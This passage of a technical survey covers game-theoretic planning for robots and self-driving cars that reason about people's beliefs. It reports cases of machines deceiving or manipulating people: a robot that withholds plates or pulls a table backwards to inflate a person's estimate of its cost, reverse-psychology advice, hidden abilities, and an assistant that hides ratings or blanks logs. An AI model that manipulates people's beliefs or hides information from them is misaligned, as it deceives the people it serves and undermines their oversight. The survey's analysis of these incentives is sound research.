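| Trusting, uniform prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Reasons fully, low prices likely | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, low prices likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Under the uniform prior, the trusting person's average estimate after one plate is 2/3 and the fully reasoning person's is 4/7. Both are above 1/3, so both people carry plates. Reasoning fully doesn't protect the second person here, because most robots that bring one plate do have a high price.

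If low prices are likely, the fully reasoning person's estimate is only 0.22. They would leave the carrying to the robot, so it gains nothing by holding back and brings all four plates. The trusting person's estimate is 0.43. It can't fall below 1/3, however likely they thought a low price was, because they assume a robot with a low price would not bring one plate. Their trust lowers their own reward from 4 to 2 and raises the robot's by only 0.4.

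(Strictly speaking, the fully reasoning person can't ignore a single plate every time. If they did, robots with low prices would stop bluffing, and a single plate would be good evidence again. One would expect some bluffing and some belief, as in poker.)

### Pulling the table away from the goal

The next test simulated a linear-quadratic game in which a robot and a person had ten seconds to push a table along a line to a goal. Each player's cost function combined the table's final error with a weighted penalty on that player's own effort. The weight on effort averaged 5 for the robot and 1 for the person, but the person initially estimated the robot's to be between 0.05 and 0.15. After every step, the person updated this estimate to reduce the difference between the push they had expected from the robot and the one they saw.

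A robot that assumed the person knew its goal always pushed the table towards the goal, and so did one that assumed it could teach them any goal. The robot with the trusting model first pulled the table away from the goal. The person's estimate of its price rose further than with the other two robots, and they took over most of the work. This robot exerted more total effort than the others, but its cost was lower because the table ended up closer to the goal. The person's cost was lower too.

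Both players probably gained because the person's first estimate was so far off. In the one-step cart example, a person who thinks the machine's effort penalty is 0.1 pushes by only 0.08, because they expect help that does not come. If they knew the penalty was 5, they would push by 0.45. Losey and Sadigh describe the pull as misleading, but it moved the estimate towards the truth, at least at first. In the plate example, the robot moved the estimate away from the truth, and only the robot gained.

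The pull also shows how much the trusting model relies on the person's trust. A robot at the Nash equilibrium would never start by pulling the table backwards, however heavily it penalized effort. An attentive observer might conclude that the robot was not playing that equilibrium. The simulated person could not reach this conclusion and instead raised the estimate of the robot's effort penalty.

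The strategy can backfire if the person does not learn as assumed. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person who never changed their estimate and one who expected the robot's current action to continue for several steps. The robot with the trusting model could do worse than the other two, because it had moved the table further from the goal and gained nothing. The loss was smaller if its planner assumed a fast learner, because the robot pulls less when it expects the person to need less persuading. Losey and Sadigh recommend starting with the assumption that the person learns fast when in doubt.

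An error in the model of the person can also give the machine a reason to manipulate them. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and recommends whether its partner should wear protective gear. The partner's trust rises when a recommendation proves right and falls when it proves wrong. Under one model of the partner, a distrustful partner ignores the robot and decides alone, and the robot's best policy is to give honest advice. Under the other, a distrustful partner does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The robot's best policy at low trust is then to give bad advice, which lowers trust further and makes the partner more likely to do the opposite.

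A bonus for correct advice, which started large and then shrank, removed most of this behaviour. But it also lowered the average mission reward from −768 to −833 when initial trust was low, the robot was accurate and the partner really did do the opposite. When the planner's model was wrongly based on reverse psychology and the partner ignored bad advice instead, the reward without the bonus was −809, compared with −711 for a planner with the right model.

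### Ten people and a falling pendulum

Losey and Sadigh also ran a study with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to move a simulated cart and balance a pendulum on it. A virtual robot also applied forces to the cart. In five trials the robot always worked to straighten the pendulum, and in five others it began by tipping the pendulum over. Half of the participants started with each version. The robot's stated objective was to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person more involved. Greater involvement is a plausible aim in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely on a robot that helps too much.

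Participants were active more of the time with the robot that tipped the pendulum (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05). Afterwards, participants rated statements on a seven-point scale.

| Topic of the statements | Robot that helped | Robot that tipped the pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
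| The robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright, as I did | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

Only the last two differences were significant. People thought they understood both robots about equally well, yet they tended to conclude that an upright pendulum was not the second robot's goal. Losey and Sadigh take this as a sign that the robot had misled them. That is only partly right, because one of the two statements behind the middle row, that the robot's objective differed from the participant's, was true. The robot was also supposed to get participants more involved.

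The study is weak evidence for the trusting model. The robot followed a hand-written rule inspired by the model, pushing in the direction of the tilt at the start and against it later, and did not plan over anyone's belief. People's extra activity also may not come from a changed belief, because someone who knew exactly what the robot was doing would still have to work harder to save a falling pendulum. A better test would change what people believe about the robot while keeping its forces the same.

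### Teaching a goal or exploiting a belief

A machine can use the same kind of planning to make its goal clear. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, study games in which one player knows everyone's costs and the others have to learn that player's goal. The uninformed players are trusting in the sense above. They act as if the informed player shared their current estimate $\hat\theta$, and they correct the estimate when its action differs from what they expected:

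$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\hat\theta}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| u_t - \pi(x_t; \hat\theta_t) \|^2.$$

Here $\pi(x;\theta)$ is the informed player's policy at the Nash equilibrium if everyone knows that its goal is $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In a linear-quadratic game with $\theta$ as a target, this policy has the form $K_x x + K_\theta \theta$, so the update becomes

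$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha K_\theta^\top \left( u_t - K_x x_t - K_\theta \hat\theta_t \right).$$

This is linear in the state, the estimate and the action. The uninformed players' actions are also linear in the state and the estimate. The informed player therefore has an ordinary linear-quadratic problem with a longer state, $(x, \hat\theta, \theta)$, and one more backward recursion solves it. Its cost at each step is

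$$\rho_1\, c(x_t, u_t, v_t; \theta) + \rho_2\, \| \hat\theta_t - \theta \|^2,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the task itself and the second term penalises any error in the other player's estimate.

Suppose the informed player just follows the policy $\pi(x;\theta)$ for its true goal. Substituting this into the update gives

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} - \theta = \left( I - \alpha K_\theta^\top K_\theta \right)\left( \hat\theta_t - \theta \right).$$

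The error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the largest singular value of the matrix in brackets is below 1. This requires that every part of the goal affect the player's actions (otherwise nobody could infer it from them) and that the step size not be too large. With a single goal variable and with $K_\theta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the factor is 0.8, so about a tenth of the error remains after ten steps.

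The proof of this convergence result uses the policy that the player would follow if everyone knew its goal. It shows that ordinary behaviour can reveal a goal, but not that a player with other priorities will choose to reveal it.

A player that puts weight on teaching can correct the other player's estimate faster by exaggerating its actions. In the numerical example, if the estimate is off by 1, ordinary play differs from what the other player expects by 0.5 and corrects a fifth of the error. An action that differed by 2.5 would correct the whole error at once, though it might be very bad for the task. In one experiment, two robot arms had to pick up a pot by opposite handles, and only one arm's controller had information about which handle that arm would take. With more weight on teaching, that arm exaggerated its movement towards its handle, and the other arm's estimate converged faster.

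The two weights therefore determine how the player influences the other player. If $\rho_1 = 0$, the player only teaches. If $\rho_2 = 0$, it changes the other player's estimate only when this lowers its own task cost, whether or not the new estimate is more accurate. The same solver handles both cases.

Li and colleagues prove that with $\rho_2 = 0$ the informed player can do better than if everyone knew its goal, even when the other player's estimate is correct at the start. The proof assumes that costs are convex and that some small change of plan would lower the informed player's cost. The gain must come from making the estimate wrong, because while the estimate stays correct, the informed player's best response is already its Nash policy. In the cart example at the start of this section, the machine lowered its cost from 0.444 to 0.431 by making the person's estimate wrong. With a large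 enough $\rho_2$, it would push by almost 1/3 in the first round and leave the correct estimate nearly unchanged.

Sometimes the informed player leaves a mistake alone. In another simulation, a person and a robot carry a table, and the robot has to learn the angle at which the person wants to hold it. The table starts at 0.6 radians and the robot's first estimate is 0.1. If the person wants 0.3, the table is already fairly close, and with $\rho_2 = 0$ the robot's estimate improves more slowly than when the person doesn't try to influence it. If the person wants 1.1, correcting the robot is worth the effort. Here the person is the informed player and the robot is the one being influenced, but the equations are the same.

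Even the teaching term leads the person to the true goal only because it contains that goal, $\theta$. If a designer replaced $\theta$ in that term with a false goal, the machine would teach the false goal, and the same convergence condition would apply. The method also assumes that the informed player knows the other's starting estimate and learning rule, which is a lot to assume about a real person. Li and colleagues suggest replanning from the observed state at each step to limit the damage from errors, but they did not test the method on human participants.

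### Opponents who expect manipulation

In several linear-quadratic games from 2026, the uninformed player knows the other's policy and allows for manipulation. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which only one player knows which of several cost functions applies. The other player updates a shared prior by Bayes' rule. An outer program chooses when and how the informed player's actions reveal information, and Riccati equations solve the game that results from each choice.

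Bayes' rule strictly limits influence here. The opponent's belief after seeing an action, averaged over all the actions the informed player might take, equals their belief before it. An action can still mislead the opponent in a particular case, but no policy can mislead them on average. In the plate example, under the uniform prior, the robots that would bring one plate to a trusting person have an average price of 4/7. The fully reasoning person estimates exactly 4/7, whereas the trusting person estimates 2/3.

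The informed player can do little more than conceal what it knows. In one of the games, a player tries to end up close to a secret target at one of two places, while an opponent tries to end up closer. The informed player moves the same way whichever target is real until about halfway through, then heads openly for the real one. It does better than if the opponent had known the target from the start, even though the opponent understands the strategy perfectly.

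Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, find the same two phases when the secret is a player's ability. A pursuer chases an evader that is more manoeuvrable along one of two axes, and the pursuer doesn't know which. Until a chosen moment, the evader moves as it would if it had the other strength. After that, it uses its real strength and the pursuer recognises it at once. A Riccati equation for each possible strength solves the second phase. The average of the results is the final cost for another Riccati equation, which solves the first phase. Only the time of the switch is left to optimise.

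In their example, the pursuer starts with much more control than the evader and loses this advantage around the middle of the game. The evader does best by hiding its strength while the pursuer has the advantage. The more abrupt the change, the closer to the middle the evader should stop hiding. However, the solution is only a candidate for an equilibrium, and it has the evader choose before learning its own strength. An evader that already knows its strength might prefer to stop pretending earlier, a possibility that Milzman and Maity leave for later work.

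Games of pure opposition leave out the interests that a driver and a car share, such as avoiding a crash. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) allows for shared interests, but its private information is about the state, not the players' goals. Two players move a common state that each sees only through a private noisy signal, so each player's actions also affect what the other infers. Both do better if they pool their signals. The benefit is about ten times as large when they want the state in opposite places as when they want it in the same place. Babichenko attributes the difference to the players' losses from manipulating each other's beliefs.

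Even a robot with the same reward as the person may do best to hide what it can do. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) models a fully rational person who doesn't know whether a robot can do the whole task or only part of it. Showing what it can do takes time, so when the task is short or the person learns slowly, the best policy can be for a capable robot to behave just like a limited one.

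In one experiment, 13 people each built eight towers of blocks with a robot arm. They identified the robot's ability correctly 48 percent of the time when it hid that ability, no better than guessing, and 75 percent of the time when it got a bonus for revealing it. They still scored higher with the robot that hid its ability (p < 0.001), and had no clear preference between the two. Thirty people who shared control of a simulated car online also scored higher when the robot hid its ability.

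The scoring in the tower task may explain much of this result. A pair gained points when the person and the robot chose the same block and lost points when they chose different ones. The robot that hid its ability made the same choices whatever that ability was, so participants could predict its next choice better and match it more easily, even though they knew less about what it could do.

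## Hidden information, probing and beliefs about beliefs

In the previous section, the machine knew what the person wanted and only the person had to guess. Real machines have to guess too, for instance about whether a driver will make room. They can wait and observe, or they can *probe*, which means acting partly to learn about the other player. Whether a planner ever probes depends on how its designer models the unknown, and the most convenient model rules out probing.

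### Why the standard controller never probes

Suppose a machine pushes the cart alone and sees its position only through a noisy sensor. The machine's best estimate of the position is $\hat x$, with variance $P$. If the cost is again the squared final position plus the squared push, the expected cost of a push $u$ is

$$(\hat x + u)^2 + P + u^2.$$

No push can change $P$, so the best push is $-\hat x/2$, the same as if the cart were known to be at $\hat x$. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*.

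The same holds over many steps if the motion is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. A new sensor reading with noise variance $V$ reduces the variance of the estimate from $P$ to

$$\frac{PV}{P+V},$$

which doesn't depend on the machine's actions. The machine could work out all of its future uncertainty before it starts, and nothing it does would reduce that uncertainty faster. Designers can therefore compute the controller and the estimator separately, the first with Riccati equations and the second with a *Kalman filter*, the standard method for updating a Gaussian estimate.

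Now suppose the unknown is how strongly a person responds. A self-driving car needs the gap in the next lane to grow by 1. If the car edges over by $u$, the gap grows by $gu$. Half of all drivers make room ($g = 1$) and half close the gap ($g = -1$). The car's cost is $(1-gu)^2 + u^2$. If the car knows $g$, it edges over by 1/2 when $g = 1$ and backs off by 1/2 when $g = -1$, at a cost of 0.5 either way. If it doesn't know $g$, its expected cost is $1 + 2u^2$, so it does best to stay put, at a cost of 1.

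Suppose the car has one earlier time step, in which the gap is already right and any movement $u$ adds a cost of $2u^2$. A certainty-equivalent car plans as if the driver's response were equal to its average, zero, so it stays put in both steps and never learns how the driver actually responds. Its total cost is 1. A car that edges over by 0.2 in the first step incurs a cost of 0.08 but observes the driver's reaction, which lowers the second step's cost to 0.5 and the total to 0.58.

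In this noise-free example even a tiny nudge would be enough. With noise, larger nudges reveal more. If the car's belief about $g$ is Gaussian with variance $P$, a nudge of $u$ reduces the variance to

$$\frac{PV}{V + u^2 P}.$$

With $P = 1$ and $V = 0.04$, a nudge of 0.2 halves the variance, while staying put leaves it unchanged.

The cart's unknown position adds to the effect of the machine's action, whereas the driver's unknown response multiplies it. If a designer treats the differences between drivers as additive noise, the model is easy to solve, but probing has no value in it, so the planner will never probe. A planner that updates its estimate at every step will also never choose to probe if it plans as though the estimate will never improve.

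### Cars that test drivers

Control theorists have studied actions that both steer a system and reveal something about it since around 1960, under the name *dual control*. One way to get a planner to probe is to reward it for learning. Sadigh and colleagues did this in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), a follow-up to their leader-follower planner. The car has several models of the driver, such as an attentive one and a distracted one, and its reward includes a term of the form

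$$\lambda\,\left[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $b$ is the car's belief about the driver and $H$ is its entropy, which is zero when the car is certain. The car planned to nudge into the driver's lane, because an attentive driver would react and a distracted one would not. In simulation and in a user study, nudging revealed the driver's state significantly better than just watching the driver.

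The designer has to choose the weight $\lambda$. If it is too small the car won't probe, and if it is too large the car will keep testing drivers to learn things it has no use for. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, removed the separate term. Their planner treats the belief as part of the state and applies dynamic programming to both:

$$V_t(x, b) = \min_u \; \left\{ c(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(x', b')\right] \right\}.$$

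A more accurate belief $b'$ lowers the later cost if it leads to better actions. The car therefore probes only as far as the expected reduction in later cost justifies the cost of probing, as in the gap example.

Solving this equation exactly is out of reach in all but the simplest cases. The planner approximates it with a tree of scenarios:

1. Sample a few possible drivers and reactions from the current belief.
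2. For each one, predict the next state and what the car would then believe.
3. Branch again from there, for a small number of steps.
4. Extend each branch to the end of the horizon without further branching or learning from observations.
5. Choose the actions with the lowest average cost over the tree, carry out the first and start again.

The belief at each branch depends on the car's own planned action, a dependence that earlier tree-based planners left out. Without it, the car would prepare for different drivers but have no reason to find out which one it faced.

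In one simulation, a driver is focused or distracted to some degree and prefers either the left or the right lane. The probing car approached along the middle of the road, which tested the driver's preference and left the car room to escape on either side. When the preference changed after six seconds, the car turned sharply right and passed. All the planners that didn't probe collided in this run. In another run, the probing car overtook in six seconds, while the robot of Peters and colleagues, which infers the equilibrium people are heading for, stayed behind the driver for the full ten seconds. The driver would have made room, but the robot never did anything to reveal this.

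Hu and Fisac ran 100 simulations of each planner at each of many settings. The new planner collided in fewer than 15 percent of runs even at its least cautious setting. The version with a separate reward for information also had few collisions, but its driving costs were consistently higher. The comparison favours both of these planners, because the simulated drivers came from the same kind of game that the planners used to predict them. Planning each 0.2-second step took about 0.48 seconds with one driver and about four seconds with three people, so this implementation was too slow for a real car.

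A probe only works on someone who responds to it. Hu and Fisac show a case in which the car learns less about a driver who prefers the left lane, because the car's movements affect that driver less. Drivers who do respond may have to brake or swerve so that the car can learn about them, and the planner's cost function covers only the car's own performance. The model also assumes that probing doesn't change the driver's hidden traits, so it doesn't cover a driver who becomes angry after repeated nudges. Hu and Fisac leave such effects to future work.

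### When somebody exploits the machine's learning

A machine that learns from people's behaviour can also learn the wrong thing from someone who is pretending. Suppose a self-driving car can't tell whether someone crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway. A rider can suddenly move towards the car's path at up to 8 metres per second, a pedestrian at only 2. If the car always prepares for a rider, it might never get past. If it relies on its best guess, it gets past quickly, but a rider who moves like a pedestrian can fool it.

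Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, treat this as a game of pure opposition, in which the other player wants a collision and knows what the car believes. The state again includes the car's belief $b$, and the game's value is

$$V(x,b) = \min\left\{ g(x),\; \max\left[\, \ell(x),\; \max_u \min_{v \in \mathcal{V}(b)} V(x', b') \,\right] \right\}.$$

The number $g(x)$ is negative if the car has crashed or left the road, and $\ell(x)$ is zero or more once the car has reached its destination. From any state with $V \geq 0$, the car has a policy that takes it safely to its destination whatever the other player does within the set $\mathcal{V}(b)$. Both players' actions affect the next belief $b'$, so the other player may act to stay ambiguous, and the car may act to force them to reveal themselves.

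The set $\mathcal{V}(b)$ contains the actions open to any type to which the car assigns at least some minimum probability, such as 20 percent. The model therefore assumes that someone the car takes to be a pedestrian can't move like a Segway rider without first doing something that raises the car's estimate that they are one. This assumption lets the car drive less cautiously, since it will have some warning before the worst case arrives.

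In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and movements typical of a Segway rider, and for more than four seconds the car couldn't tell which they were. The car then turned left. To keep threatening it, the person had to move in a direction that the model doesn't allow a Segway rider to take. This revealed that they were a pedestrian, and the car turned right and passed safely in front of them.

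In a simplified version with five state variables, a computer could solve the game on a grid. In 1,000 simulations in which the person kept to the assumption, the car never crashed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A car that prepared for every type at all times didn't crash either but took 6.27 seconds. A car that planned only for the most likely type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11 percent of runs.

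The full version has 18 state variables, too many to solve on a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to play both sides. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the road. The "contingency" car drops unlikely types but ignores what it might learn later.

| Simulated person | Most likely type only | Contingency | Every type | Deception Game |
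| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceiver who keeps to the assumption | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceiver who breaks it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Attacker who takes no account of the car's belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Noisily rational person heading for a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The second row shows the method's weak point. A deceiver who could make the car almost rule out the dangerous type, and then act like that type without warning, would defeat the method in over a third of runs. The car that prepared for every type did better here, but it failed to reach its destination in time in most runs, even with the noisily rational person. In theory it is safe against all of these people, but it crashed in up to 22 percent of runs, so the trained networks were clearly some way from the exact solution and do not inherit its safety guarantee.

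Few pedestrians want to be hit by a car, so the last row matters most for ordinary traffic. The gain in that row came even though there was no deception to defend against. An opponent who tries to fool the car is a useful worst case, but drivers who have learned that a car backs down when they look aggressive might have a weaker incentive to fool it too.

### Why beliefs multiply

In that game, the person knew what the car believed. If both players have private information, each has to estimate what the other believes.

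Take the one-step cart game again, but let the machine and the person each see the starting position $x$ through their own noisy sensor. Write $E_M$ for what the machine expects given its reading and $E_H$ for what the person expects given theirs. The best responses become

$$u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_M[x] + E_M[v]\right), \qquad v = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_H[x] + E_H[u]\right).$$

The machine has to predict $v$, which depends on the person's estimate of $x$ and on the person's prediction of $u$, which depends on the machine's estimate, and so on. Substituting each equation into the other gives

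$$u = -\tfrac{1}{2}E_M[x] + \tfrac{1}{4}E_M E_H[x] - \tfrac{1}{8}E_M E_H E_M[x] + \dots$$

The terms are the machine's estimate of the position, its estimate of the person's estimate, its estimate of the person's estimate of its own estimate, and so on without end. If both players could see the cart, every term would contain the same $x$ and the series would add up to $-x/3$, the Nash equilibrium from earlier.

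In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to define equilibria in such games without writing out the whole series. Everything that a player privately knows becomes that player's *type*, and the probabilities of the types are common knowledge. Here a player's type is their sensor reading. Suppose the position comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and each sensor's errors have the same variance as the position itself. Each player's best estimate is then half their reading. If the machine's estimate is $e$, it expects the person's to be only $e/2$, because the person's sensor has its own errors and the person also corrects towards zero. If both players push by a fixed share $k$ of their estimates, the machine's best response requires

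$$k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{2}\right),$$

so $k = 2/5$. A single linear rule replaces the whole series.

This works because the game has only one step. In a longer game, each player's push also depends on past estimates and moves the cart, which affects the other player's later readings. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) explains that an optimal policy may then need the player's entire history of observations. Each player also has a reason to act to inform or confuse the other, so estimation and control can no longer be solved separately.

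### Four ways to stop the regress

If all players receive the same observations, they **share one belief**, and each knows what the others believe. The common belief becomes part of the state, and the planner can work backwards as before. This suits machines that exchange sensor data. It doesn't suit a driver and a car, which see different things, and it can't represent one player knowing something that the other doesn't.

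**Players could be restricted to linear policies**, meaning linear functions of a Gaussian estimate, as in the one-step example. However, nonlinear policies can do better. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen gave an example with linear motion and Gaussian noise in which two controllers that share a quadratic cost do better with a nonlinear policy than with any linear one.

One approximation is to cut off the series. In the one-step example, stopping after the machine's estimate of the person's estimate gives a push of $0.375e$ instead of $0.4e$, and including one more term gives about $0.406e$. Later terms hardly matter because the weights halve with each term and the estimates also shrink towards zero. They would matter more in a game where each player's best action depended more strongly on the other's.

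**Each player can assume that the other shares its estimate.** It then predicts the other's action from its own private estimate. In the one-step example, the machine would push by $e/3$, which is too little because it overestimates how much the other player will help. The rule is crude, but neither player has to estimate the other's estimate.

Guan and colleagues combine the last three for a game in which a pursuer and an evader have directly opposed objectives. Their algorithm first holds the policies fixed and works forwards in time to find how each player should update their estimate, then holds these update rules fixed and works backwards to find new policies. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, but there is no proof that it will reach that point.

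They compared the result with an equilibrium in which the players reason to unlimited depth. The cost of the game differed by 1 percent when both players had equally good sensors, and by 8 and 4 percent in two cases where one player could see almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. The players' paths could still differ a lot. These percentages compare a game where both players' reasoning is limited with one where both players' reasoning is unlimited. They don't show how much a player with limited reasoning would lose to one who reasons further, which would matter more for a machine that somebody wants to exploit.

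In one of their examples, better information helped the pursuer more than greater manoeuvrability did. Making the pursuer's sensor much noisier in one direction raised its cost to 2.6 times the original. Making the pursuer 50 percent more manoeuvrable in that direction then lowered the cost only to 1.9 times the original.

*Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* extends the approach to any number of robots whose interests may partly agree. Each robot again assumes that the others share its estimate. The resulting policies reduced the robots' average cost by up to 40 percent compared with policies that ignored the noise. The robots could also take fewer measurements by watching mainly the neighbours whose positions affect their own actions. In the best case, they used 79 percent fewer groups of measurements, with a 4.2 percent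 higher cost.

The method finds only local equilibria among policies of a fixed linear form, and the robots receive one another's policies and update rules before they set out. Sharing these in advance is reasonable for a team of lunar rovers, one of the paper's intended applications, but a driver has never agreed to any such rules. A car that assumes the driver shares its estimate also can't represent a particular mistake the driver is making, such as not having seen a cyclist, so it can't plan to warn the driver or to exploit the mistake.

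### Herding a robot into the light

Even with one joint belief, a machine may have reason to influence others to gain information. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every player knows the others' costs, movements and sensors, and that one player's belief about another matches that other player's belief about themselves. It leaves out reasoning of the form "I think they think that I think".

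Their algorithm extends the iterative linear-quadratic method described earlier. It describes the belief by a mean and a covariance matrix. The matrix records how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors are related, and it becomes part of the state. The algorithm accepts new policies only if every player's cost falls, and otherwise takes a smaller step.

Adding the covariance requires a lot of computation. The time per iteration grows in proportion to $N^7 n^6$, where $N$ is the number of players and $n$ is the number of state variables for each, so doubling the number of players makes each iteration take about 128 times as long. Solving a game between two simulated racing cars from scratch still took about a tenth of a second. The time grows linearly with the horizon, whereas for many other methods of planning under uncertainty it grows exponentially.

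In a simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, a robot has to know where another robot is at the end of the run, but its sensors work well only in lit areas. The other robot is only trying to keep its speed and avoid a collision. The first robot drives towards it from the dark side, making it swerve into the light, although the first robot's cost function has no term for herding. When the researchers left future changes in uncertainty out of the planning, the first robot had no reason to influence the other.

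Certainty equivalence fails here for a different reason than in the driver's response example. The sensor noise depends on where the robots are, so moving them changes how informative the sensor readings are. A car also gets more information by edging forward to see past a parked van, or by slowing down so that a cyclist comes out from behind the van.

They also tested the planner in simulated races, in which a faster car started behind a slower one. Each car had its own noisy sensors and ran its own program, so the cars' beliefs did not match, although the method assumes they do. One rival program predicted that the other car would repeat its current action whatever happened. Another solved the game but treated its present uncertainty as fixed.

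| Faster car | Slower car | Faster car wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full planner | No reaction expected | 82% |
| No reaction expected | Full planner | 64% |
| Full planner | Fixed uncertainty | 77% |
| Fixed uncertainty | Full planner | 63% |
| Full planner | Full planner | 67% |

Schwarting and colleagues report that the full planner won 44 percent more races than the program that expected no reaction, which means it won 59 percent of them, averaged over both starting positions. Against the program with fixed uncertainty it won 57 percent, and the rival collided nearly ten times as often. Planning for better information helped the cars overtake, because a car that expected to know its position more precisely could plan to pass through a narrower gap. Some manoeuvres also increased the rival's uncertainty about its own position, for instance by forcing it to brake hard.

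### A helpful assistant that hides things

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant whose goals exactly match the person's could have a reason to keep that person uncertain, as competitors in a race do. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant have the same reward, but the assistant doesn't fully know what it is. In the partially observed version, each may also see things that the other doesn't. An action interferes with the person's observations if it gives the person less information than another available action that is otherwise equivalent.

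Free information can never hurt a single decision maker, because they can ignore it. But an assistant can also learn from what a person does, and the person may reveal more when they know less. Emmons and colleagues prove that this can make it worthwhile for the assistant to interfere with what the person observes, if the person considers only the immediate outcome of each choice.

In an invented example, a person chooses one lunch and the assistant then orders four more. The person prefers either Thai or Italian food, and getting the preferred kind is worth 1. At the first lunch, one of the two restaurants is also much better, and choosing it is worth an extra 2. The ratings show which one it is. For the four later lunches, the restaurants are equally good.

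| | First lunch | Four later lunches | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person sees the ratings and picks the better restaurant | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Assistant hides the ratings and the person picks by taste | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Person sees the ratings but picks by taste to inform the assistant | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Person tells the assistant their taste, then sees the ratings | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

If the person sees the ratings, the assistant learns nothing about their taste from their choice and has to guess at the later lunches. Hiding the ratings lets the assistant learn their taste, which it has no other way of doing. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive to hide them disappears if the person plays optimally, taking into account what the assistant will learn, or if they have a channel for communicating their preferences. The last two rows show these two conditions. The channel is the more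 practical remedy, and in this example it also gives the best result.

Emmons and colleagues also prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take an interfering action even when the person plays optimally. Suppose an assistant knows whether a program is safe to install, and all it can do is show the person a log or blank it out. If the assistant blanks the log only when the program is unsafe, a person who knows this policy can infer from a blank log that the program is unsafe. The policy as a whole therefore conveys information even though blanking the log removes some. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and at that level the classic result that information can't hurt extends to two cooperating players. An outside observer who sees an assistant delete a log can't tell from that alone whether the assistant is withholding information from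 the person.

A third incentive comes from modelling the person as noisily rational, as many planners in this field do. Suppose one option is always better than another, by 2 on half the days and by 6 on the rest. Under the usual exponential model, a person who knows which kind of day it is picks the worse option 12 percent of the time when the difference is 2 and almost never when it is 6, for an average loss of 0.127. A person who knows only that the average difference is 4 picks the worse option 1.8 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.072. An assistant that relied on this model would hide which kind of day it is for the person's own good. If real people don't make mistakes in the way the model predicts, it would be withholding the information without benefit to them.

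## How people adapt over repeated encounters

A commuter may meet the same kind of self-driving car every morning. Most planners in the earlier sections use a static human model, so if the commuter braked when the car cut in on Monday, they predict the same reaction on Friday. But by Friday the commuter may have learned what the car is going to do, and may react differently.

### Thirty-six encounters with one car

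Sagheb and colleagues tested how long the influence of a leader-follower planner lasts. Their car treated every encounter as a separate game. Its reward increased as the person drove more slowly, with a penalty for collisions. Participants earned points for progress along the road and for avoiding collisions, so the car and the person had opposite interests over the person's speed.

Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or try to pass. The ten in-person participants drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. The table compares the last encounter with the first.

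| | Online: choosing to pass | In person: progress along the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | More often (Z = −4.58, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | More often (Z = −3.84, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (Z = −1.16, p = 0.248) | Further (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001) |
| All three | More often (Z = −5.80, p < 0.001) | Further (t(29) = −5.95, p < 0.001) |

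The car's influence faded everywhere except in the online roundabout, where it had little influence to begin with. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

The in-person drivers first practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, so their later progress is unlikely to have come just from getting used to the controls. But they couldn't practise getting past another car on an empty road, and no comparison group met a car whose objective wasn't to slow them down. Some of their progress may therefore reflect general skill at getting past other cars. That explanation is less plausible for the online participants, who only had to choose from a menu.

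### A rule that changes more slowly than the behaviour

The remedy that Sagheb and colleagues propose gives the person two hidden quantities. The *strategy* $z$ describes how they are driving at the moment, for example defensively or aggressively. The *rule* $\phi$ describes how that strategy responds to the car, for example "slow down if it merges" or "speed up to block it". With $a^M$ and $a^H$ for the machine's and the human's actions, the model is

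$$a^H_t = \pi_H(s_t, z_t),$$
$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^M_t, a^H_t, z_t, \phi_t),$$
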